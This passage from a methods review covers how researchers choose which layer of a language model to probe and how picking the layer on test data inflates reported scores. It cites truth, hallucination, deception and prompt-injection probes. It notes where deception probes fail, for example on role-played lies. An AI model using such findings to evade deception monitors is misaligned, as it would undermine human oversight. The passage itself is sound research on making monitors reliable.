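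The same calculation gives about 2.5 times as much optimism, or 0.3 to 4.8 points, for a typical sweep over 32 layers with 200 test examples. This estimate is probably somewhat too high, because probes on 32 neighbouring layers make mistakes that are more alike than those of probes on 12 widely spaced layers.

Even the largest measured effect was smaller than some of the variation between random seeds. In a preliminary check on five models, repeating the measurement with three random seeds gave standard deviations of up to 4.2 points for a single model and task.

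### When the chosen layer moves

In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) studied whether a probe can find the right answer when the model gives a wrong one. Each prompt assigned eight tasks to eight named entities, added random tokens as a distraction, and asked for one entity's task. In each run, they trained probes on 200 prompts, chose the layer on another 200 and tested on the last 200. They ran each model with three random seeds, and the chosen layer changed between seeds in 10 of 16 models.

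The chosen layer can be expected to change between runs with so few validation prompts. A probe that is right half the time has a standard error of 3.5 points on 200 prompts, so layers within a few points of each other will often switch ranks. The reported accuracy is unaffected, since it comes from separate test prompts. The six models whose layer never changed probably have a clearer peak in accuracy across layers. If five layers were equally good and the runs were independent, the same layer would score highest in all three runs only 4% of the time.

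Miglani and colleagues found a similar instability in diffusion language models that write code. They reported the highest AUROC across layers without using separate data to choose the layer. When they reconstructed the curves from saved results, the peak fell at a different layer in five of the six models, but its height hardly changed. Peaks ranged from 0.67 to 0.81 across the six models in the original estimates, and from about 0.68 to 0.82 in the reconstruction. Sampling noise may not explain all of the movement between layers, because the two versions also handled the final normalization differently.

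If the peak moves along a flat plateau, the choice of layer has little effect on accuracy, but choosing it on the test data inflates the reported score most there.

### Early truth probes and their successors

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained small neural networks to classify 6,084 statements as true or false. They tried five layers in each of two 32-layer models, always training on five topics and testing on a sixth. The abstract gives average accuracies of 71% to 83%, depending on the model. These match the scores of the best layer in each model, which was layer 20 in OPT-6.7b and layer 16 in LLaMA 2 7B. They don't describe using separate data to choose the layer, but they publish the scores for all five.

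To check those published scores for inflation, one can choose the layer for each topic that has the highest average accuracy on the other five topics, much as in the spelling study. The choice is layer 20 all six times for OPT and layer 16 all six times for LLaMA 2, so the averages do not change. The best layers led the runners-up by 2.1 and 2.4 points, and with only five candidate layers and thousands of statements, luck had little influence.

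The choice of layer mattered more when the text changed. On 245 sentences that OPT had written, the layer 28 probe was the most accurate, at 63.6%, compared with 60.3% for layer 20. Azaria and Mitchell call this lead statistically significant. If their test compares the 14 training runs, it accounts for variation in the probes' starting weights but not in the sentences, which were the same in every run. With 245 sentences, the standard error of each accuracy is about 3 percentage points.

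Two later studies reused this classifier but chose its layer differently. *LUMOS* (2026) selects the layer with the highest AUROC on held-out development data. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tests six layers and reports the best one for each model and probe. It chooses that layer using the original statements and keeps it for the altered versions.

Keeping the layer fixed is sensible, but it can slightly exaggerate how much altering the statements lowers a probe's score. Any luck that helped get the layer chosen raises the original score in full, but may carry over only partly to the altered statements. With six layers and 1,000 independent statements, this could add at most 3 points to the apparent drop, which could explain a drop of 2 points but not one of 20.

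### Other ways of choosing

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, chose a layer using activation patching rather than probe accuracy. They replaced one hidden state at a time in LLaMA 2 models and measured how much this shifted the output between "TRUE" and "FALSE". One group of influential states lay at the end of the statement, and they probed the deepest layer in that group, layer 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. This method avoids inflating the reported accuracy by picking a layer that scored well by chance, but another layer might have been easier to read. They also report a logistic regression trained directly on the test set, which they label as an oracle baseline.

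In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) used probes to predict whether a model's answer was wrong. They chose a layer for each token position on validation data and tested on up to 10,000 separate examples. They found that probes work best on the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about Connecticut. For Mistral-7b-Instruct on trivia questions, probing those tokens gave an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.76 for the best other position in the main comparison. Choosing a layer that scored well by chance cannot explain a gain that large on separate test data.

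The widest search was in *How well do truth probes generalise?*, a forum post that compares 1,440 probes, combining eight training methods, 18 datasets and 10 layers. Choosing the best of these on 2,000 test questions could inflate the chosen probe's accuracy by up to 4.3 points. The post avoids this by choosing on validation data and reporting test results. It also expresses each probe's accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy of the best probe trained on the target dataset. Choosing that reference probe on the test data would have inflated its accuracy and made all the other probes look worse.

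*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* summarizes how researchers chose the layers for two well-known safety probes. McKenzie and colleagues (2025) built a probe for high-stakes conversations and chose layer 31 of 80 by cross-validation on the training data. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built a deception probe that reads layer 22 of 80. They also compared layers using trained probes, but the summary does not specify which data they used.

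The table compares the selection methods in these 12 studies.

| Study | Data that chose the layer | Data behind the reported score | Same data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell | Held-out topics | Held-out topics | Yes; scores for all five layers published |
| Marks and Tegmark | Patching experiments, not probe scores | Held-out statements and other datasets | No |
| Orgad and colleagues | Validation set | Test set | No |
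| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | Unclear from the summary | Separate deception scenarios | Unclear |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Cross-validation on training data | Separate evaluation sets | No |
| *How well do truth probes generalise?* | Validation set | Test set | No |
| *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* | Original statements | Original and altered statements | Yes for the original statements |
| *LUMOS* | Development set | Multiple-choice questions | No |
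| *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* | Strictest test set | Strictest test set | Yes; described as the strongest signal |
| Miglani and colleagues | Cross-validated scores | The same scores | Yes; listed as a limitation |
| Ravulapalli and colleagues | Validation set | Test set | No |
| *Character Information in Language Models* | Two of three folds | The remaining fold | No, though the folds are not fully separate |

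Four of the 12 studies chose the layer using at least some of the data on which they reported results. None of the four calls its score an upper bound, although the prompt-injection study comes close by describing it as the strongest signal in each model. The 12 studies are influential or especially relevant to layer choice, not a random sample, so the share is weak evidence of how common the practice is.

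The prompt-injection study also provides some evidence on how well a layer chosen this way performs on new data. Its later experiments kept the best layers by default. For Qwen3 8B, AUROC was 0.976 on the data used to choose the layer and 0.965 on about 15,000 decision points from two other benchmarks. The benchmarks may differ in difficulty, so the difference of 0.011 doesn't isolate the selection effect, but the original score was clearly not a fluke.

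### How much to discount a best-layer score

If researchers chose the best of about 32 layers using their test data, it is reasonable to subtract roughly 2 points from the reported accuracy for a test set of 200 examples, or 1 point for 1,000. These figures assume that the probes are about 80% accurate and make mostly the same mistakes at different layers.

Correcting for a selection effect of this size rarely changes the conclusion that a probe can read a property at all. On Azaria and Mitchell's six topics, a classifier trained on the best OPT layer reached 71% accuracy, compared with 54% for the same classifier trained on BERT embeddings.

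The selection effect matters much more when the scores being compared are close. In Miglani and colleagues' test of DiffuCoder, the probe's AUROC was 0.842, while a simple measure of the model's own uncertainty reached 0.838. The probe benefited from a search over layers, and the test covered only 19 programming problems, so its lead of 0.004 could easily be due to selection. Miglani and colleagues conclude that probes had no consistent advantage over the models' own confidence, and correcting for selection would only strengthen that conclusion. A middle layer's lead over the last layer could also be due to selection if it is only a point or two on a few hundred examples.

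Claims about which layer makes a property easiest to read are also unreliable, even when the score is accurate. If a different seed would have selected another layer, a claim such as "the signal peaks at layer 20" is too precise. Reporting the range of layers that perform about equally well would be better.

Comparisons within one study can give similar results even when the layer is chosen differently. The spelling study estimated what share of a rise in probe accuracy came from asking about the specific property rather than something else. Preliminary runs that used the peak layer gave shares of 70%, 40% and 72% for three tasks, all within two percentage points of the final results. Both sides of these comparisons used the same kind of search, so much of the bias probably cancelled.

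Unfamiliar data can lower scores far more than correcting for selection does. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* chose its layers using only training data. Three of its five deception probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 on new examples of the same kind, but the best probe reached only 0.706 on role-played lies. Probes for high-stakes conversations had an AUROC 0.20 to 0.28 lower on real conversations than on synthetic prompts.

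Validation can select a poor layer if its examples do not resemble the target. When von Klinski and colleagues tested two versions of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes, their usual validation procedure chose layers 4 and 5 of 80. They instead used role-play examples to select layers 22 and 36. For one probe, this change raised AUROC on one test from 0.505 to 0.956. For the other, it raised AUROC from 0.645 to 0.862 on one test but lowered it from 0.520 to 0.170 on another. These differences are more than ten times the largest selection effect in the spelling study.

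## Ways to choose a layer without the test data

Without the test data, a researcher can choose a layer using other labelled examples, a fixed rule about depth, or the shape of the unlabelled activations. In a comparison on five language models, choosing by validation loss did about as well as the best label-free rule at spotting wrong answers to questions, but worse on summaries. Performance drops much more when the validation set leaks information or doesn't resemble the data the probe will be used on.

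### A three-way split

Ravulapalli and colleagues used the simplest method with labels, a split into equal training, validation and test sets, but fitted the final probe afresh:

1. Fit a probe at every layer to the training set and pick the layer that does best on the validation set.
2. Fit a new probe at that layer to the training and validation sets together.
3. Score this one probe on the test set.

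Step 2 is optional, but it lets you train on the validation labels after choosing the layer. For a 32-layer model, the procedure takes 33 fits.

This method's results depend too heavily on one random split. The chosen layers ranged from 49% to 92% of the way through the models, and in most models a new seed changed the choice. Only a third of the labels end up in the test set, which is a serious drawback when labels are scarce.

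### Cross-validation with related examples kept together

Cross-validation makes each label outside the test set serve for both training and choosing:

1. Set aside a test set.
2. Divide the remaining examples into five folds, with related examples always in the same fold.
3. At each layer, train on four folds and score on the fifth. Do this five times, so that each fold serves once for scoring, and average the scores.
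4. Pick the layer with the highest average.
5. Fit a new probe at that layer to all five folds and score it on the test set.

Examples are related if they share something a probe could memorize. These include two versions of one statement, paraphrases, turns from the same conversation and prompts built from one template. Each group of related examples also has to be either entirely in the test set or entirely outside it.

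*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) shows how splitting paired examples at random can distort held-out accuracy. Yen trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B to detect a conflict between a passage and what the model already knows. The training data included two versions of each passage, the original and one with the right answer replaced by a wrong one. A random split often put one version in the training set and the other in the held-out set. At layer 8, this gave a held-out accuracy of 24.4%, below the 50% expected from guessing. When both versions were kept on the same side of the split, accuracy was 56%.

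Leakage usually raises scores, but here it lowered them because the twins have opposite labels. With 852 training states of 3,584 numbers each, a probe can fit its training data almost perfectly. It then gives a held-out passage nearly the same score as its twin in the training set, and so gets the label wrong. Paraphrases that share a label would have raised accuracy. In both cases the curve partly measures how well individual passages can be identified from each layer, so it is useless for choosing a layer.

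*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* used five-fold cross-validation and kept each pair within one fold. To save compute when sweeping the layers, it used a probe that needs no iterative fitting, whose direction is the average state of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones. In a 32-layer Llama model, the best layer was 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and 20 for high-stakes conversations.

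The choice of layer for deception rests on very small differences in AUROC, which was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20 and exactly 1.000 at layers 12 and 13. The rule selected the earliest layer with the best score, which was layer 12. The study also used the chosen layers for other kinds of probe, which might have performed best at different layers.

### Nested cross-validation

With 200 labels in total, any fixed test set is either too small to be informative or too expensive. Nested cross-validation avoids the problem by testing on every example once:

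1. Divide all the labelled examples into five outer folds, keeping related examples together.
2. Set one outer fold aside and choose a layer by cross-validation within the other four.
3. Fit a probe at that layer to those four folds and score it on the outer fold.
4. Repeat with each of the other outer folds and average the five scores.
5. To get a probe for actual use, choose a layer once more by cross-validation on all the examples, and fit the probe there.

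The average in step 4 estimates how well the whole procedure performs, including its search over layers. The main evidence that this method works comes from Varma and Simon's simulations, where it removed almost all of the bias.

The five rounds may well pick different layers. Layers 14, 15, 15, 16 and 22, for example, would suggest a broad peak around the middle of a 32-layer model. Choosing the most frequent layer and reporting its average score on the outer folds would be a mistake, because those folds would have influenced the choice.

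The table compares the three methods for a 32-layer model and 200 labeled examples, assuming a true accuracy of 80%. The three-way split divides the examples into equal thirds, and the simple cross-validation sets aside a fifth of them for testing.

| Method | Probes to fit | Examples tested | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-way split | 33 | 67 | 4.9 |
| Cross-validation plus a test set | 161 | 40 | 6.3 |
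| Nested cross-validation | 966 | 200 | about 2.8 |

Even with nearly a thousand fits, running the language model is usually the slow part, and that happens only once. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, trained small neural networks on 9,000 examples at all 32 layers of a Llama model and computed their validation losses in about 30 seconds. At that rate, 966 fits would take about 15 minutes, and logistic regressions on 200 examples should be much faster.

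### A fixed depth

Odonnat and colleagues propose a rule for language models that requires no search. The probe reads the normalized input to the feedforward network at 60% of the model's depth, which is block 19 in a 32-block model or block 48 in an 80-block model.

This gained an average of 2.44 points over the last layer's residual stream across nine models, or 86% of the gain available at each model's best location. Accuracy improved on 21 of the 24 tasks and in 78% of the 216 model-task pairs. Most of the gain comes from where in the block the probe reads rather than from the layer's depth.

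The team chose the rule's depth and location in the block using the same nine models and test scores it used to evaluate the rule, so the rule has not been tested on fresh data. Luck is probably a minor problem, because the rule has only two settings and is based on thousands of scores. Whether it transfers to a new model family is less certain. A rule derived from Llama and Gemma alone would have selected 50% depth, 20 percentage points away from Qwen3's peak. Deriving the rule with one family left out at a time would show how much accuracy it loses on an unseen family.

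For image models, the best fixed location was instead inside the last layer's feedforward network. It recovered 42% of the available gain and improved accuracy in 64% of cases. A fixed location therefore has to be chosen using models and tasks similar to the new ones.

### The first peak in intrinsic dimension

Intrinsic dimension is an estimate of how many numbers it takes to locate a point within the cloud of activations at a layer. If all the activations lay on a curved sheet, their intrinsic dimension would be 2, even if each activation consisted of 4,096 numbers.

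Wang and colleagues estimate it from distances between neighbours. For each state, let r1 be the distance to its nearest neighbour, r2 the distance to its second nearest, and μ = r2 / r1. If the states are spread evenly on a small scale, then in d dimensions

P(μ > m) = m^(−d)

On a line, where d is 1, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half of the states. In ten dimensions this happens for only one state in a thousand, because the two distances are almost always similar. The average of ln μ is 1/d, so its inverse gives a simple estimate of d. (The software that the researchers used fits a line instead, based on the same formula.)

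In their models, intrinsic dimension often peaked in the middle layers and again, usually higher, near the output. They suggest that the first peak reflects abstract meaning and the second the return of details about wording as the model prepares its next token. Their rule looks for the first peak:

1. Estimate the intrinsic dimension at every layer, using the token position that the probe will read.
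2. List every layer with a higher value than both of its neighbours.
3. Going from early to late, discard a peak if the values over the next w layers rise at every step and end above it.
4. Pick the first peak that remains, or the earliest one if none does.

For example, a 12-layer model could have the values 8, 11, 10, 12, 15, 18, 17, 16, 14, 15, 20 and 19. With w set to 3, the rule discards the peak at layer 2 because the next values are 10, 12 and 15. It picks layer 6, which is followed by a fall, although layer 11 has the highest value. With w set to 7, the rule would keep layer 2, because the values after it do not rise for seven layers in a row. Wang and colleagues used 7 for most models and 3 for the smallest, without explaining why, but changing w barely affected the results in most of their tests.

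The rule was tested on five sets of questions and two sets of summaries. The probe was a small neural network that read the last token of the model's answer and predicted whether the answer was wrong. The table gives the average AUROC at the layer each rule picked.

| Task and model | First peak | Lowest validation loss | Highest intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.7253 | 0.7250 | 0.6843 |
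| Questions, Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.8531 | 0.8457 | 0.8071 |
| Questions, Llama 3.1 8B base | 0.7895 | 0.7853 | 0.7373 |
| Questions, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7542 | 0.7536 | 0.7238 |
| Questions, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.7061 | 0.7105 | 0.6476 |
| Summaries, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.6080 | 0.5910 | 0.5997 |
| Summaries, Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.7711 | 0.7116 | 0.7342 |

On questions, the first-peak rule and validation loss perform about equally well. Across 25 combinations of model and question set, the first-peak rule scored higher in 11, the same in seven and lower in seven. On summaries, it scored higher in all four comparisons, by 0.014 to 0.068.

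Validation loss may not be the strongest baseline. An overconfident probe can have a high loss and still rank examples well, and AUROC measures only ranking. On Mistral's summaries, choosing the layer by validation loss did worse than even choosing the one with the highest intrinsic dimension, so it seems to have led to unusually poor layers there. Choosing by validation AUROC would have been a fairer comparison.

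The researchers say they arrived at the rule by examining the curves of the two Instruct models on the five question sets, which also supply their main results, so the summaries and the other three models are better tests of it. On those three models, the rule's lead over validation loss ranged from −0.004 to +0.004, so most of the evidence for the rule comes from the summaries.

Using intrinsic dimension also saves little. Computing it for all 32 layers took 10 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for validation loss, and the researchers still used validation labels to decide which version of each probe to keep. The estimate also needs many unlabelled examples. Its relative error is roughly 1/√N for N states, or 10% with 100 prompts, which could easily create false peaks. Most of these experiments used 10,000 prompts.

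Token position mattered far more than the choice between the two rules. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct often kept writing after answering the question. Reading the last token of its first sentence, instead of the last token of the whole response, raised AUROC from about 0.725 to 0.875 with either rule.

### The Stable Geometry Index

Batra and colleagues combine several geometric measures into one score per layer and pick the layer with the highest:

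G(l) = R(l) + C(l) + S(l) + P(l)

Most of the terms come from the singular values of the matrix of states, σ(1) ≥ σ(2) ≥ … ≥ σ(q), which describe how far the states spread in each of their main directions. The method first rescales each measure across the layers of one model, so that each layer is compared only with other layers of the same model.

| Term | What raises it | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
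| R | singular values that don't follow a power law | (1 − x)², where x is how well a straight line fits log σ(i) against log i |
| C | spread over many directions | Z · (1 + Z), where Z is the rescaled effective rank, exp(−Σ p(i) · log p(i)) with p(i) = σ(i) / Σσ |
| S | no extremely weak directions, and high intrinsic dimension | two rescaled versions of σ(1)/σ(q), with low ratios scoring high, plus the rescaled intrinsic dimension |
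| P | a position near 80% of depth | d⁴ · (1 − d), where d is relative depth |

Batra and colleagues call the terms equally weighted, but C can reach 2 and S almost 3, while R and P stop at 1.

In tests on 12 encoders, covering 383 combinations of model, dataset, readout and probe, choosing a layer with the index gained 1.20 points over using the last layer (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.54). The oracle layer gained 3.00 points, and effective rank, the best single measure, gained 0.45. Choosing the layer with the highest intrinsic dimension lost 0.90 points, and that rule also did poorly in hallucination detection. For decoder-only models, the index gained only 0.11 of a possible 1.60 points, but half of those tests read the first token, which contains nothing about the rest of the question.

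The formula has no fitted weights, but someone had to choose its squares, exponents and preferred depth. The researchers compared it with ten variants on the same 383 combinations, and the published version beat them all. Dropping one term reduced the gain to between 0.00 and 0.94 points, and doubling one reduced it to between 0.38 and 1.08. If the researchers used such scores to design the formula, the published gain of 1.20 points includes some selection optimism from choosing among formulas rather than layers.

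A separate test on four larger models is more independent, although it reused datasets from the main study. The layer chosen by the index beat the last layer in all four models, by 0.89 to 5.11 points. The gain was smallest for Qwen3.5-4B, the only decoder-only transformer, where the oracle layer was another 2.90 points better.

The main results omit two obvious comparisons, a fixed depth of 80% and a layer chosen on validation data. The first would show how much the geometry adds to the depth term. The researchers compared the index with a learned weighted mix of all layers, but that mix did worse than the last layer alone. In their project, computing the geometry took 2.2 GPU-hours and training probes took 50.1, so the index could save considerable time in a study of dozens of models, though the saving is negligible for a single new probe.

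### Validation data that favour the wrong layer

Even a correct data split can lead to a poor choice of layer if the validation task differs from the real one. Yen wanted to use his probe on a language model that breaks biographies into single claims. He altered a year in each biography, and the probe had to separate 108 claims in which the model restored the true year from 62 in which it copied the altered one.

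Probe accuracy averaged 88% at layer 20 and 82% at layer 28, the last layer, on held-out data of the same kind as the training data, with pairs kept together in the split. On the biography claims, layer 28 did better, with an AUROC of 0.98 compared with 0.63 at layer 20.

This is better evidence against layer 20 than for layer 28. Computing the 0.98 required labels for the claims, and the contrast is so easy that random directions at layer 28 gave AUROCs from 0.09 to 0.91. After correction for the search over 21 layers, only layer 28 did better than random directions, and only for two of the three ways Yen drew them.

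Von Klinski and colleagues first selected layers for two deception probes by taking the earliest layer with the highest validation AUROC, which gave layers 4 and 5 of 80. One probe was trained on identical statements paired with an instruction to be honest or dishonest. The other was trained on the answers "Yes" and "No" to a question about whether the model was being deceptive. In both cases a word or two reveals the label, so very early layers can probably reach the maximum score, and a rule that breaks ties by taking the earliest layer would then select them.

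Choosing the layers on role-play examples instead helped on some tests, but a better layer can't make up for misleading training data. This method moved the first probe to layer 22, where its AUROC was still only 0.438 when true and false answers followed the same description of a character.

When several layers tie at the maximum validation score, the score gives almost no information about which of them to use. Harder validation examples are the best remedy. Without them, the middle of the tied range is probably a safer choice than its earliest layer, though neither this study nor the one that chose layer 12 for deception tested this.

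### Choosing on data that resemble deployment

Training and validation data don't have to come from the same source. Suppose a researcher has 2,000 synthetic prompts and 150 labelled conversations from real users. The researcher can train a probe at every layer on the synthetic prompts, use 75 of the conversations to choose a layer, and test the probe from that layer on the other 75.

With so few conversations, and equal numbers of positive and negative examples, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.055, which is too large to distinguish two layers that differ by 0.02. The conversations can still reveal a very poor layer, such as the early layer whose deception probe did little better than guessing on one test. A sensible compromise is to shortlist layers on the larger synthetic set, then use the real conversations to reject any that fail badly.

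Without any real examples, a researcher can imitate the change in data by holding out one whole source at a time, such as a topic, a type of attack or a dataset. The researcher trains a probe at each layer on the remaining sources, scores it on the held-out one, and picks the layer with the best average score. This would have been useful for the prompt-injection probes on Qwen3.5 9B, which separated their training data at most layers but failed on new attacks at many of them.

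Data used to choose the layer cannot also serve as test data, however realistic they are. Von Klinski and colleagues chose the two layers using existing role-play examples, then tested the probes on new personas and other new datasets.

### Matching the method to the number of labels

The right method depends mostly on the number of independent labelled examples. Two hundred prompts made from 100 matched pairs count as 100 examples. The boundaries in the table are approximate. They are based on the standard error of an 80% accuracy, which is 7.3 percentage points with 30 validation examples, 2.8 with 200 and 1.8 with 500.

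| Independent examples | How to choose the layer | How to score the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | one depth fixed in advance | grouped cross-validation at that depth |
| 100 to 1,000 | nested cross-validation over every second or fourth layer | average over the outer folds |
| More than 1,000 | three-way split over all layers, with at least 500 validation examples | test set, once |

For a decoder-only model and a label that describes a whole text, a reasonable fixed choice is 60% of the way through the layers, preferably at the normalized input to the feedforward network. Other model families need other depths. For hallucination detection, someone with thousands of unlabelled examples could use the first-peak rule instead. Someone with more labels can add the layers these rules suggest to the candidates. However many labels there are, some of the selection data should resemble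 the data the probe will be used on.

For small datasets, Yen recommends publishing the full layer curve, the scores of random directions, a control in which the two classes differ in as little else as possible, and a probe trained directly on the target examples. For layer choice in particular, a report should include:

- the validation score of every layer tried, with standard errors, and a note on any test curve that it played no part in the choice
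- the data that decided the layer, how the split grouped related examples, and how many combinations of layer, token position and settings were in the search
- the chosen layer, the total number of layers, the numbering scheme, and whether the state is normalized
- the layers chosen in other folds or with other seeds, and the range of layers within one standard error of the best
- the test scores of the chosen layer and the last layer on the same examples

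Most of this fits into two sentences, for example: "We chose layer 18 of 32 (counting from 1, before normalization) on 500 validation prompts, and repeating the choice on five resamples gave layers from 15 to 20. Test accuracy was 84% at layer 18 and 82% at the last layer."
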